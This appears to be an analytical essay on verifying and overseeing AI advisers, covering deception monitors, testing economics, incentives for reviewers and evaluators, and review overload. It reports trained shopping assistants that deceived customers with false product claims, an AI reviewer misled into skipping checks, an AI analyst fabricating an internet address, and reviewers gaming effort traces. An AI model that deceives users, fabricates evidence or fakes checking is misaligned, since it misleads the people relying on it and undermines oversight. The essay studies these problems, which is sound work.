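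In the 2024 model, the evaluator's observations depend only on what happened, not on what the agent says about it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants, whose words shape the customer's beliefs. The assistant sees the full details of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. A purchase that fails the customer's requirement is worth −1, buying nothing is worth 0, and a suitable purchase is worth up to 1, depending on its price. When a simulated customer gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. One trained assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

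Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customer see a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback. True value rose during training and ended above zero. The simulation doesn't have to be accurate for this to help, because the assistant can't improve the outcome by making the purchase sound better. Most of the evidence comes from a language model playing the customer, although a study with human participants also favoured the delayed feedback.

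The 2024 model also assumes that the agent sees everything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) analyses games in which the human and the AI assistant each have only their own partial observations.

Li and colleagues argue that hand-specified belief models don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They let a second AI system, the monitor, read the full record of each run and report any deception. A fixed verifier then checks the report. The monitor earns c for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no deception, and −c for anything else, while the agent receives a penalty for each accusation that the verifier accepts. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, the agent avoids deception in every equilibrium if the expected penalty for each deceptive policy exceeds that policy's gain from evaluation error. B hides a failure in 20 per cent of runs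 and gains 0.2, so any penalty above 1 per hidden failure meets the condition. This is stricter than necessary, since a penalty above 0.5 makes A score higher than B.

The guarantee still holds with an imperfect verifier if the verifier's average score for any report, on any run, is off by less than c/2 and the penalties are large enough to allow for the error. This condition is demanding because a single kind of deception that reliably fools the verifier would break it. The theorem also assumes that the monitor has the full view the evaluator lacked, so it solves the original problem only where someone can supply that view.

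Li and colleagues report that their method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0 per cent at reducing deception in role-play. At completing tasks without deception, it beat the strongest alternative by 15.3 per cent on question answering with a search tool and 39.8 per cent on online shopping. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. The agents were Gemma and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. More capable agents may be better at deceptions that neither the monitor nor the verifier recognises. Reading the full record of every run also costs money, and for long tasks a principal may prefer to check only some of it.

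## How much checking of a recommendation is worth its cost?

Suppose an owner whose aims are exactly the firm's now decides on launches. (Professional checkers may have different aims, which is a separate problem.) The owner knows that one product in ten is faulty. Before acting on the product head's recommendation, the owner can pay 8 for a test that finds 90 per cent of faults. If the test finds a fault, the owner will cancel the launch.

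### What a test is worth

Launching without the test loses 64 on average. With the test, which costs 8, the average is 0.9 × 40 − 0.01 × 1,000 − 8 = +18, because only one product in a hundred reaches the market with a fault. Cancelling is worth 0, so the owner would pay up to 26 for the test.

The test is worth buying only when q, the chance of a fault, is between about 0.9 and 22.9 per cent. Compared with launching untested, testing saves 900q and costs 8, so it isn't worth its cost when q is below 8/900. Above 22.9 per cent, the expected gain from launching products that pass is less than the cost of the test. The test adds the most value, 26.6 after its cost, when q is 1 in 26, where the owner would otherwise be indifferent between launching and cancelling.

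Real tests also reject some sound products and take time. The table shows what happens if the test rejects one sound product in ten, and if the delay also costs a tenth of the profit on a sound launch.

| Test | Average result at q = 0.1 | Range of q in which testing pays |
|---|---|---|
| No false alarms, no delay | 18.0 | 0.9% to 22.9% |
| Rejects 1 sound product in 10 | 14.4 | 1.3% to 20.6% |
| Also delays the launch | 11.2 | 1.7% to 18.4% |

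False alarms do more damage when most products are sound. If the chance of a fault is 0.02, the owner can expect 19.2 from launching without a test. A test that rejected more than about a quarter of sound products would then leave the firm worse off than no test.

A decision-maker who fears blame can be more cautious than this arithmetic justifies. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) describe a clinic whose doctors could use an AI system to help read scans for cancer. A correct all-clear is worth 1, a cancer found 2, a false alarm −1 and a missed cancer −10. Using the AI raises the average value per patient from 0.18 to 0.400. But for one patient in a hundred, a doctor using it misses a cancer that they would have found alone. Lehner and Yeo assume that a review uncovers 80 per cent of these cases and that the clinic loses a further 30 for each one uncovered,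 while hardly anyone notices when the AI helps to find a cancer. The clinic's average with the AI then falls to 0.152, so it does better by refusing advice that improves diagnosis. The numbers are illustrative, and a penalty of 26 instead of 30 would reverse the result.

### How long to keep looking

The owner can usually choose how much to test as well as whether to test. Suppose that spending t on testing misses an existing fault with probability e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average spending needed to find one. This assumes that the tester never gets a better idea of where to look. A test that costs 8 and finds 90 per cent of faults fits the formula if κ = 8/ln 10, or about 3.47.

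Let L be the loss from an undetected fault, which is 1,000 here. The owner wants to minimise

t + qL e^(−t/κ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (qL/κ) e^(−t/κ) = 1, so the owner should stop when one more unit of testing would prevent only one unit of expected loss. The best amount is therefore

t* = κ ln(qL/κ),

or nothing if qL is less than κ. For the launch, t* is 11.7. Spending that much finds 96.5 per cent of faults and raises the average result from 18 to 20.9. Some testing now pays at any fault chance above κ/L, or 0.35 per cent. That is lower than the 0.9 per cent for the fixed test because the owner can buy a smaller amount.

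Substituting t* into the formula gives the share of products with an undetected fault as q e^(−t*/κ) = κ/L, whatever the value of q. Lijo (2026) concludes in *Counting the Bandages* that when people check drafts written by AI, a more reliable adviser saves checking time but leaves as many errors in the final work, until the adviser is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact result depends on the exponential formula, and Lijo found that with other detection curves the error rate in the final work changes as the adviser improves.

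### The cost of misplaced trust

Suppose the owner believes the fault chance is q/m when it is really q. The owner spends κ ln m less on testing, and the share of undetected faults rises from κ/L to mκ/L. The expected loss from those faults rises from κ to mκ. As long as the owner still does some testing, the mistake therefore costs

κ(m − 1) − κ ln m = κ(m − 1 − ln m).

Underestimating the fault chance by a factor of ten costs 6.7κ, while overestimating it by the same factor (m = 1/10) costs 1.4κ. Underestimating costs more because the savings on testing grow only with the logarithm of m, while the loss from undetected faults grows in proportion to m.

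| True chance of a fault | Best spending | Undetected faults | Spending if the owner believes a tenth of the true chance | Undetected faults | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.5 | 0.35% | 7.5 | 3.5% | 23.3 |
| 10% | 11.7 | 0.35% | 3.7 | 3.5% | 23.3 |
| 3% | 7.5 | 0.35% | 0 | 3.0% | 19.0 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 0.35% | 0 | 1.0% | 2.9 |
| 0.3% | 0 | 0.30% | 0 | 0.3% | 0 |

At a fault chance of 10 per cent, the mistake turns an average gain of 20.9 into a loss of 2.4, even though it reduces the amount of testing. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, trusting too much never increases the time a checker spends or reduces the number of errors that get through.

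He concludes that it is better to trust too little than too much. That holds only if the distrustful owner still launches the products that pass testing. An owner who mistook a 0.1 chance of a fault for 0.9 would cancel without testing and forgo the whole 20.9. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which may increase with longer testing.

The owner needs an estimate of the error rate q, which audits can provide. If n audits in a row find no error, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that q is below about 3/n. To justify launching without any test, the owner would need about 3L/κ clean audits, or roughly 860. A firm with a few launches a year will never collect that many, but a firm whose AI system writes hundreds of similar reports a week could collect them within months.

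### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, because an experimenter can set the true error rate and choose what to tell the reviewer. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs containing nine financial figures. Lijo had put an error in at most one figure per brief. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions were to count each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as a loss of 600. Checking all nine figures was therefore worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5 per cent, of briefs contained an error.

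When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 per cent of reviews it checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and from 10 per cent upwards it always checked every line. The formula for t* predicts a gradual increase in checking. Partial checking had some value here too, because a single lookup caught about a third of the errors.

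Lijo then told the reviewer that 3 per cent of briefs contained an error, when the true figure was 30 per cent. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer knew the true rate. Using the values in the instructions, the false error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to errors equivalent to 135 minutes per brief. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer called the 3 per cent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

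The experiment shows that stating a false error rate can stop an AI reviewer from checking. It doesn't show that reviewers trust too much of their own accord, because checking nothing was a sensible response to a stated rate of 3 per cent. Lijo also tested only one reviewer model and planted the errors himself. When he looked for natural errors in 140 briefs by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, he found none. Having Sonnet review Haiku's briefs cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone and took 3.2 times as long, with no gain in accuracy.

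### Inspecting the options or asking for a proposal

*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) models a principal, such as an owner with many possible products, who must choose one of n options or none. Option i is worth Xᵢ to the principal and Yᵢ to the agent. The principal must decide which options to inspect and whether to ask the agent, who knows every value but may lie. Inspecting option i costs the principal cᵢ and reveals Xᵢ. Before inspecting, the principal knows how likely each value of Xᵢ is but nothing about what the agent wants. The principal commits to a rule in advance and may choose an option without inspecting it.

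Suppose there are 100 product ideas, each of which has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. Inspecting an idea costs 1, the same as an idea's expected value. Working alone, the principal does best by picking an idea without inspecting it, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If the agent proposes one idea, the principal can inspect it and accept it only if it is good. The chance that at least one idea is good is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4 per cent. The agent gets nothing from a rejected proposal, so it will propose a good idea if there is one. If it proposes nothing when no idea is good, the principal's expected payoff is 0.634 × (100 − 1) = 62.8.

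Always inspecting the proposal can also fail. If the only option is certain to be worth 10 and costs 10 to inspect, inspecting it first yields a net value of 0, while choosing it without inspection yields 10.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues therefore let the principal use whichever approach has the higher expected payoff. Let A be the highest average value of any single option, which the principal can get by choosing that option without checking it. Let B be the average of the highest Xᵢ − cᵢ, counting negative amounts as zero. This is what the principal would earn on average if the agent always proposed the best option. An agent with its own tastes will instead propose its favourite among the options that the principal would accept. The principal can exclude mediocre favourites by raising the minimum value it accepts, but this makes it more likely that no option qualifies. With a well-chosen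 minimum, the principal still earns at least B/2 on average from the proposal rule.

They also prove that if asking the agent is free, no rule in their model can guarantee more than A + B. If M is the larger of A and B/2, then A + B is at most 3M, so the better approach earns at least a third of the best possible guarantee. If all options cost the same to inspect, a similar rule earns at least half.

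In general, this method guarantees at most a third of the best achievable payoff. Suppose two options are free to inspect and each has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 100, while a third is certain to be worth 1 and costs 1 to inspect. Inspecting the first two, and taking the third uninspected if neither is worth 100, earns 2.97 on average. Because A = 1 exceeds B/2 = 0.995, the method chooses without inspecting and earns an average of 1. A principal who calculated the proposal rule's actual expected payoff, instead of using its guaranteed minimum, would earn 1.99 on average.

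The guarantee weakens if the principal has to pay to consult the agent. A fee of a quarter of B reduces it from a third to a quarter. More importantly for the launch, the model assumes that no option is worth less than zero. Choosing blind is a safe fallback only under that assumption, so it isn't safe for an owner who could lose 1,000.

### Speed and quality at work

Studies of AI at work often report the time saved without weighing it against the errors. Lijo weighed the two for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without the AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those with the AI and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0 per cent of the time. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 0.245 extra errors per consultant gives 47 minutes, so the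 AI was worth using on this problem only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less time than that.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double, within twelve months, the number of code changes they merged. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

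| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The company's total output of changes grew 3.1 times and its pool of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment. He et al. estimate the gain from AI at about 1.46 times, lower than the raw doubling, because output per developer was also rising for other reasons. This estimate is uncertain because they couldn't assign AI use at random.

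Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If AI-written code was reliable enough, the company was right to check less of it. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, defects that take time to appear, and code that is hard to maintain, so the company may not have found the errors yet.

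Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary changes in open-source AI projects, and that the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-written code took 11.8 per cent more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes spent about 20 per cent longer in review.

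Making a recommendation easier to check may help more than making it more accurate. For the launch, halving the fault chance to 5 per cent would save 2.4 in testing but leave undetected faults at 0.35 per cent, whereas halving κ would save 4.6 and also halve undetected faults.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that seems to have been used more once its findings were easier to check. The researchers built it for a university's security centre, where analysts decide whether each alert is a real attack. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted a report. At first it described its findings in words, and analysts used it on only three alerts in about four weeks, partly because they felt they had to repeat the searches themselves. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the original sources. In the last four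 weeks of the study, analysts used the assistant on 48 per cent of alerts. Other things changed too, including the assistant's instructions, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

The analysts tended to either keep the draft's text almost whole or write their own report from scratch, but they often kept the text without accepting its conclusions. Across 108 tickets, each recording an alert and its outcome, they reused at least some of the text in 91 per cent, kept the assistant's verdict in 67 per cent and kept its recommendation in 69 per cent. Whenever they overruled a recommendation, they chose no action instead. Often they had information the assistant lacked. In 15 cases the draft expressed uncertainty about a type of network connection that analysts knew was ordinary among students. One analyst also asked where an internet address had come from and found that the assistant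 had made it up.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30 to 50 per cent of their time, compared with the analysts' own recollection of how long tickets used to take. One of them had quoted 8 minutes for a routine ticket, but their measured median was 20.6 minutes. Nobody independently checked the final verdicts, so the study can't show whether the analysts' decisions became more or less accurate.

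### When output outgrows review

These calculations all assume that the decision-maker can get as much checking as is worthwhile. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) considers what happens when reviewers run out of time. The load on reviewers is the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. If the load grows at 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers postpones that point by ln 2/ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the load helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

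Better AI doesn't necessarily solve this, because the number of errors also depends on the volume of work. At the company with the AI mandate, output grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the error rate would have had to fall by about two thirds to keep the number of faulty changes constant. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold.

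In the launch example, overloading the testers lets many more faults through. Suppose the firm doubles its launches, with the same fault chance of 0.1, but its testers can still do only 11.7 worth of testing in total. Spending on testing each product falls to 5.8, and the share of products launched with an undetected fault rises from 0.35 to 1.9 per cent. Because there are also twice as many launches, the number of undetected faults rises almost elevenfold. The firm's average gain still rises from 20.9 to 23.0, so an owner who counted only the firm's money would approve the expansion. But if each undetected fault also costs customers 500, the combined gain to the firm and its customers falls from 19.1 to 4.4.

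Naito's model is theoretical, and he hasn't estimated its growth rates from data. He intends it for institutions such as patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people submit. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. A firm, by contrast, can set its own output target to match its capacity for review.

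AI reviewers could also add capacity faster than hiring does. In Lijo's experiment, they caught every planted error when they checked all nine figures, but a reviewer could compare each of those figures with a published source. However, in a survey of software developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that those who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Overloaded developers may be more likely to adopt AI review, which would hide some of its benefit.

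## Will the people who check recommendations check enough?

An employee who checks an AI system's work usually does all the checking but bears only a small part of the loss from any fault that gets through, whereas an owner who tests a product before launch bears the whole loss. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) worked out how much checking such an employee would choose to do, and when the employer would be better off without the AI.

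### By hand, unchecked or checked

In their model, a worker hands a task to an AI with probability d and then puts effort s, between 0 and 1, into checking the result. The worker succeeds with probability p_w alone, and the AI with probability p_a. Checking catches an AI error with probability φ(s), which rises with effort but ever more slowly. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. The chance of success is therefore

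p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w,

and the average cost of the work is

d[C_v(s) + φ(s)(1 − p_a)C_w + C_a] + (1 − d)C_w,

where C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking.

The worker and the employer both want success, but they weigh it differently against effort. In the paper's default numbers, the worker gains 8 from success, loses 6 from failure and bears the full cost of effort. The employer gains 14, loses 12 and bears only 0.3 of the worker's cost, for instance through pay. The worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent, and the AI costs nothing to run. Checking costs s, and doing the task by hand costs 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency. The table uses β = 0.5, so working by hand costs 2.5. The two checkers in the last rows would catch 37.5 and 50 per cent of the AI's errors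 at full effort, but the table gives results for the effort they would actually choose.

| | Effort on checking | Chance of success | Worker's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | 0.75 | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| AI, unchecked | 0 | 0.65 | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| AI, mediocre checker | 0.49 | 0.71 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| AI, good checker | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.55 | 7.34 |

Handing the task to the AI without checking raises the worker's utility by 1.1 and lowers the employer's by 1.85. A worker who could catch fewer than about 26 per cent of errors with full effort won't check at all. The mediocre checker does some checking but stops too soon. If this worker checked with full effort, the employer's utility would be 7.06, which is higher than if the task were done by hand. The employer benefits from the AI only if the worker could catch more than about 43 per cent of errors.

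Huang and colleagues prove that the worker always ends up in one of these three regimes: manual work, unverified delegation or verified delegation. For any given checking effort, the worker's utility is linear in d, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. A small change in skill can therefore move the worker from one extreme to the other. For example, a faster worker with β = 0.8, who loses only 1 unit of utility by doing the task by hand, ignores the AI until their full-effort detection rate reaches 41 per cent, then delegates every task and checks with an effort of 0.75. At that point the employer loses about 0.2, because the worker is good enough at checking to want the AI but not good enough for the employer to benefit. If heavier use of the AI itself increasingly reduces the worker's utility, delegation rises gradually, but some workers still delegate when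 they shouldn't.

### When a better AI does harm

Suppose the faster worker could catch only 17 per cent of errors even with full effort. With an AI that succeeds 65 per cent of the time, the worker does everything by hand. If the employer buys one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the worker saves 1 in effort by delegating and loses only 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 from worse results, so the worker delegates every task and checks none of them. Success falls from 75 to 70 per cent. The employer loses 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 from the extra failures and recovers 0.3 from the saved effort, so the better AI leaves it 1.0 worse off.

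A worker who won't check prefers to delegate once the gap between p_w and p_a is below C_w/(b_W + ℓ_W), where b_W and ℓ_W are the worker's gain from success and loss from failure. Here that threshold is 7.1 percentage points, but the employer benefits from delegation only when the gap is below 1.2 points. So an AI that succeeds between 67.9 and 73.8 per cent of the time leaves the employer worse off than having no AI, while one with a higher success rate leaves the employer better off.

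Mistaken beliefs can cause the same switch. If the poor checker believes an AI's success rate is 70 per cent when it is actually 65 per cent, the employer loses 2.3. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats this kind of misperception as central to whether a more capable AI improves the results of people working with it.

### One radiologist's numbers

Huang and colleagues show how an employer might estimate these quantities, using data from 33 clinicians who diagnosed patients with and without an AI. For one clinician, with only 38 cases, they counted a diagnosis as a success if it matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded in 17 cases (0.447), the AI alone in 14 (0.368) and the two together in 15 (0.395), so the clinician's checking improved on the AI by one case. The average time per case fell from 172.5 to 116.8, presumably seconds.

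From these figures, they infer that the clinician caught 9.3 per cent of the AI's errors and that checking took up 106.7 of the 116.8. They infer how much the clinician cared about success by assuming that this amount of checking was best for the clinician, so the data can't contradict that assumption. They chose the employer's stakes themselves. They describe the exercise as a mapping of data to parameters, not a test of the model. The fitted values imply that this clinician would do best to work without the AI.

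### Vigilance gets more expensive

The worker's return from checking is proportional to 1 − p_a, the chance that there is an error to find. The good checker in the table would stop checking once the AI succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time, but the employer would want some checking until it succeeded 98.4 per cent. The employer could offer more pay for checking, but Bastani and Cachon showed in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that the pay needed to keep a human supervisor vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

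Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, derive the result as a special case of a more general theorem. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer chooses an effort e, which costs c(e) and catches an error with probability q(e). If the employer pays R for each correct item, the reviewer's average payoff per item is

R(1 − p(1 − q(e))) − c(e).

The reviewer stops adding effort where R p q′(e) = c′(e), so the payment needed for a given effort is R = c′(e)/(p q′(e)). Halving the AI's error rate p doubles that payment. The table uses their example, in which q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and shows what is needed for a reviewer to catch 80 per cent of errors, at an effort cost of 0.32.

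| AI's error rate | Average pay per item | Loss per error that would justify the pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.84 | 98 |
| 1% | 79.84 | 9,980 |
| 0.1% | 799.84 | 999,800 |

The last column grows a hundredfold from row to row, because the pay rises tenfold while the number of errors caught falls tenfold.

The reason is the same one that made it expensive to pay the product head for sound products. A lazy reviewer of an AI that is right 99 times in 100 collects nearly all of the money. Yin and colleagues also consider any scheme that depends only on which outputs are correct and never pays less for more correct work, including spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy. They prove that pay under any such scheme must grow without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. The guaranteed growth is much slower here, though. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, the lower bound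 grows with log(1/p), so cutting the error rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises it by half. A clever scheme might therefore be far cheaper than the table suggests.

Both results assume that pay can't be negative. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a wage of 0.48 per item would be enough if the employer could also fine the reviewer 80 for each missed error. Fines would average only 0.16 per item, but each one would be 250 times what the effort costs the reviewer, and the fine also rises tenfold with each step down the table.

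*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, says that a rational firm in this position may delay adopting the AI, rely on it without oversight, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Using an earlier model, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) similarly found in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a principal who wants effort from a human agent is more likely to let that person decide, and to invest less in the AI's reliability.

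The Wharton summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. This can make checking much cheaper. If the AI's overall error rate is 1 per cent but all its errors fall in a known tenth of the items, the error rate within that tenth is 10 per cent. The firm can then pay for checking only there, at an average of 0.78 per item instead of 79.84.

### Do reviewers slacken in practice?

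Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés. Some received recommendations from an AI. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a better AI performed worse than those with a poorer one. They spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice.

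People can put less effort into checking an AI and still trust it too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people tried less hard when the AI was confident but also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own evidence. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide alone when it was confident.

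These experiments varied the AI's advice but not the reviewers' pay, so they support the argument's first claim, that good AI reduces effort, more than its second, that money could restore it. *When Thinking Pays Off*, by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, argues that the usual reward structures encourage people to rely on AI advice even when their own judgement would have been better. To settle whether money can restore effort, an experiment would have to keep the AI the same and change only what reviewers earn for catching its mistakes.

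Time may matter as much as money, because a bonus can't do much to improve checking when reviewers have too little time for each item. Some evidence comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions leave them fewer hours for each application. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

### Planting errors

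Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in a fraction ρ of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus b for each one corrected. A reviewer who cares only about average pay then chooses the effort e at which ρ b q′(e) = c′(e). The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this condition, so a better AI no longer weakens the incentive. In the example above, planting errors in 5 per cent of items and paying 16 for each correction makes the reviewer catch 80 per cent of errors, for an average bonus of 0.64 per item. If the AI errs 1 per cent of the time, this is worthwhile when a real error costs more than about 84, before counting the expense of planting errors.

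The scheme fails if reviewers can tell planted errors from real ones, because they could then collect the bonuses and approve everything else without checking it. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine mistakes that someone has already corrected, but a firm with a very reliable AI will have few of those. In their simulations on survey and protein data, the method reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 70 to 80 per cent less money. The simulated reviewers behaved exactly as the theory predicts, so the results are weak evidence of how much the method would save with real reviewers.

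### Paying for effort and penalising failure

An employer who can observe checking could pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues add a reward of 0.2 for each unit of checking effort and find that more workers check and fewer harm the employer. For the mediocre checker in the earlier table, the reward raises effort from 0.49 to 0.75. The employer is still 0.19 worse off than if the worker had done the task by hand, compared with 0.50 without the reward. Even the best reward, about 0.34, leaves the employer 0.03 worse off.

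In practice, employers observe traces of effort, such as minutes spent or boxes ticked, which a reviewer can produce without thinking. For example, an AI reviewer that runs the existing tests and then approves the work leaves such a trace. Checks that use planted errors are harder to game, since the reviewer has to find the errors.

Shifting liability to the reviewer works for only some people. Suppose the employer doubles the worker's loss from a failure, from 6 to 12. The mediocre checker now makes a full effort, and the employer's utility rises from 6.25 to 7.06. A worker who can't spot the AI's errors at all still prefers to delegate, because doing the task by hand takes too much effort. The penalty lowers that worker's utility from 3.1 to 1.0 without benefiting the employer. Naito quotes the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame in this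 way without having real control. Liability can also backfire when the AI is good, as when the clinic refused advice that improved its diagnoses because it feared blame.

### Keeping checkers skilled

Training, by contrast, generally benefits both the worker and the employer. If the mediocre checker learned to catch as many errors as the good one, the worker would gain 0.30 and the employer 1.09. Huang and colleagues find that improving a worker's checking is usually a cheaper way to reach a required standard than making them faster at the task. They assume that a unit of either skill costs the same to teach, and an employer would have to find out whether that is true. The exception is the faster worker who jumps from manual work to delegation, because in that case a little training made the employer worse off.

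Skills also fade. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model, which it credits to Singh and colleagues, in which people learn from cases where the AI fails and lose skill on cases they leave to it. To keep their skill constant, they must work on at least a share

h = γ/(λπ + γ)

of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, λ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If λ and γ are equal, staff must work on 67 per cent of cases when the AI fails half the time, 91 per cent when it fails one time in ten and 99 per cent when it fails one time in a hundred. For radiology, the paper puts the share above nine in ten, which would leave little point in having the AI.

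These results depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from confirming that the AI was right. If confirming it teaches them half as much as diagnosing a failure, the last two figures become 65 and 66 per cent. A more reliable AI still requires more human practice, but the difference hardly matters.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Some people at AI companies judge whether a new model is safe to build and release. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that their pay gives them a reason to approve it. Nearly all staff at these companies receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. An evaluator who warns that a model is unsafe could therefore lose a lot of money. The post proposed paying evaluators in cash instead.

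Equity can be a good incentive for an evaluator. In the launch example, someone paid in shares would oppose any launch with a fault chance above 3.8 per cent, just as the owners would. But between 2.6 and 3.8 per cent, they would favour launching even though customers lose more on average than the owners gain. Equity is also a bad incentive when evaluators can sell their shares before a fault appears.

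The strongest objection in the replies was that an alarm is more credible when the evaluator holds equity. Colleagues know the evaluator is losing money by raising it, and they may listen more readily to someone paid the same way they are. The commenter who made this objection still favoured cash on balance. Another reply said a company should act on the estimated risk according to rules it has set in advance, no matter how loyal the evaluator seems. The first commenter agreed, but didn't expect companies to work that well.

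Credibility may be worth less than it seems when missed faults are expensive. Suppose one product in ten is faulty, and launching a sound product earns 40 while launching a faulty one loses 1,000. Suppose also that an evaluator paid in cash flags every faulty product but also one sound product in ten. A firm that cancels whatever this evaluator flags earns 0.81 × 40 = 32.4 on average. If the evaluator instead holds shares and never raises a false alarm, but flags only 60 per cent of faulty products, the firm averages 0.9 × 40 − 0.04 × 1,000 = −4. The cash-paid evaluator's alarms are less credible but still right more than half the time, so a sensible board would act on them. A board that ignored them would go back to losing 64 on average.

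Commenters also argued about how much it would cost to replace equity with cash. One put the pay of mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it equity, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would cost roughly an extra $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. At the same rates, paying 50 evaluators in cash would cost about an extra $30 million a year. The company would have to decide who counts as an evaluator, which is awkward when senior managers make the final decision and hold equity themselves.

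Someone else suggested paying evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then awarding a huge prize. Someone pointed out in reply that this would exclude good evaluators who have no other income, and that the rest might take money from other sources with conditions attached.

Paying evaluators in cash removes a reason for them to stay silent, but a fixed salary gives them no financial reason to look very hard for flaws. A company could plant a flaw in a test model and pay evaluators for finding it, but the flaws it knows how to plant may be very different from the ones it most needs them to find.

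## How should a decision-maker use advice from an adviser who may be misaligned?

When nobody can check a recommendation, the decision-maker can still choose how much to trust it, which decisions to delegate to the adviser, and whom else to ask. The best choices depend on how much the decision-maker knows about the adviser's aims.

### When the bias is known

Suppose the owner has to set the marketing budget for a launch on a scale from 0 to 1. The best budget for the firm, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the product head knows it. If the firm spends a, the owner loses (a − θ)². The head always wants to spend 0.1 more than θ, and so loses (a − θ − 0.1)². The owner knows about this bias.

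An owner who ignores the head does best by spending 0.5, which loses 1/12, or 0.0833, on average.

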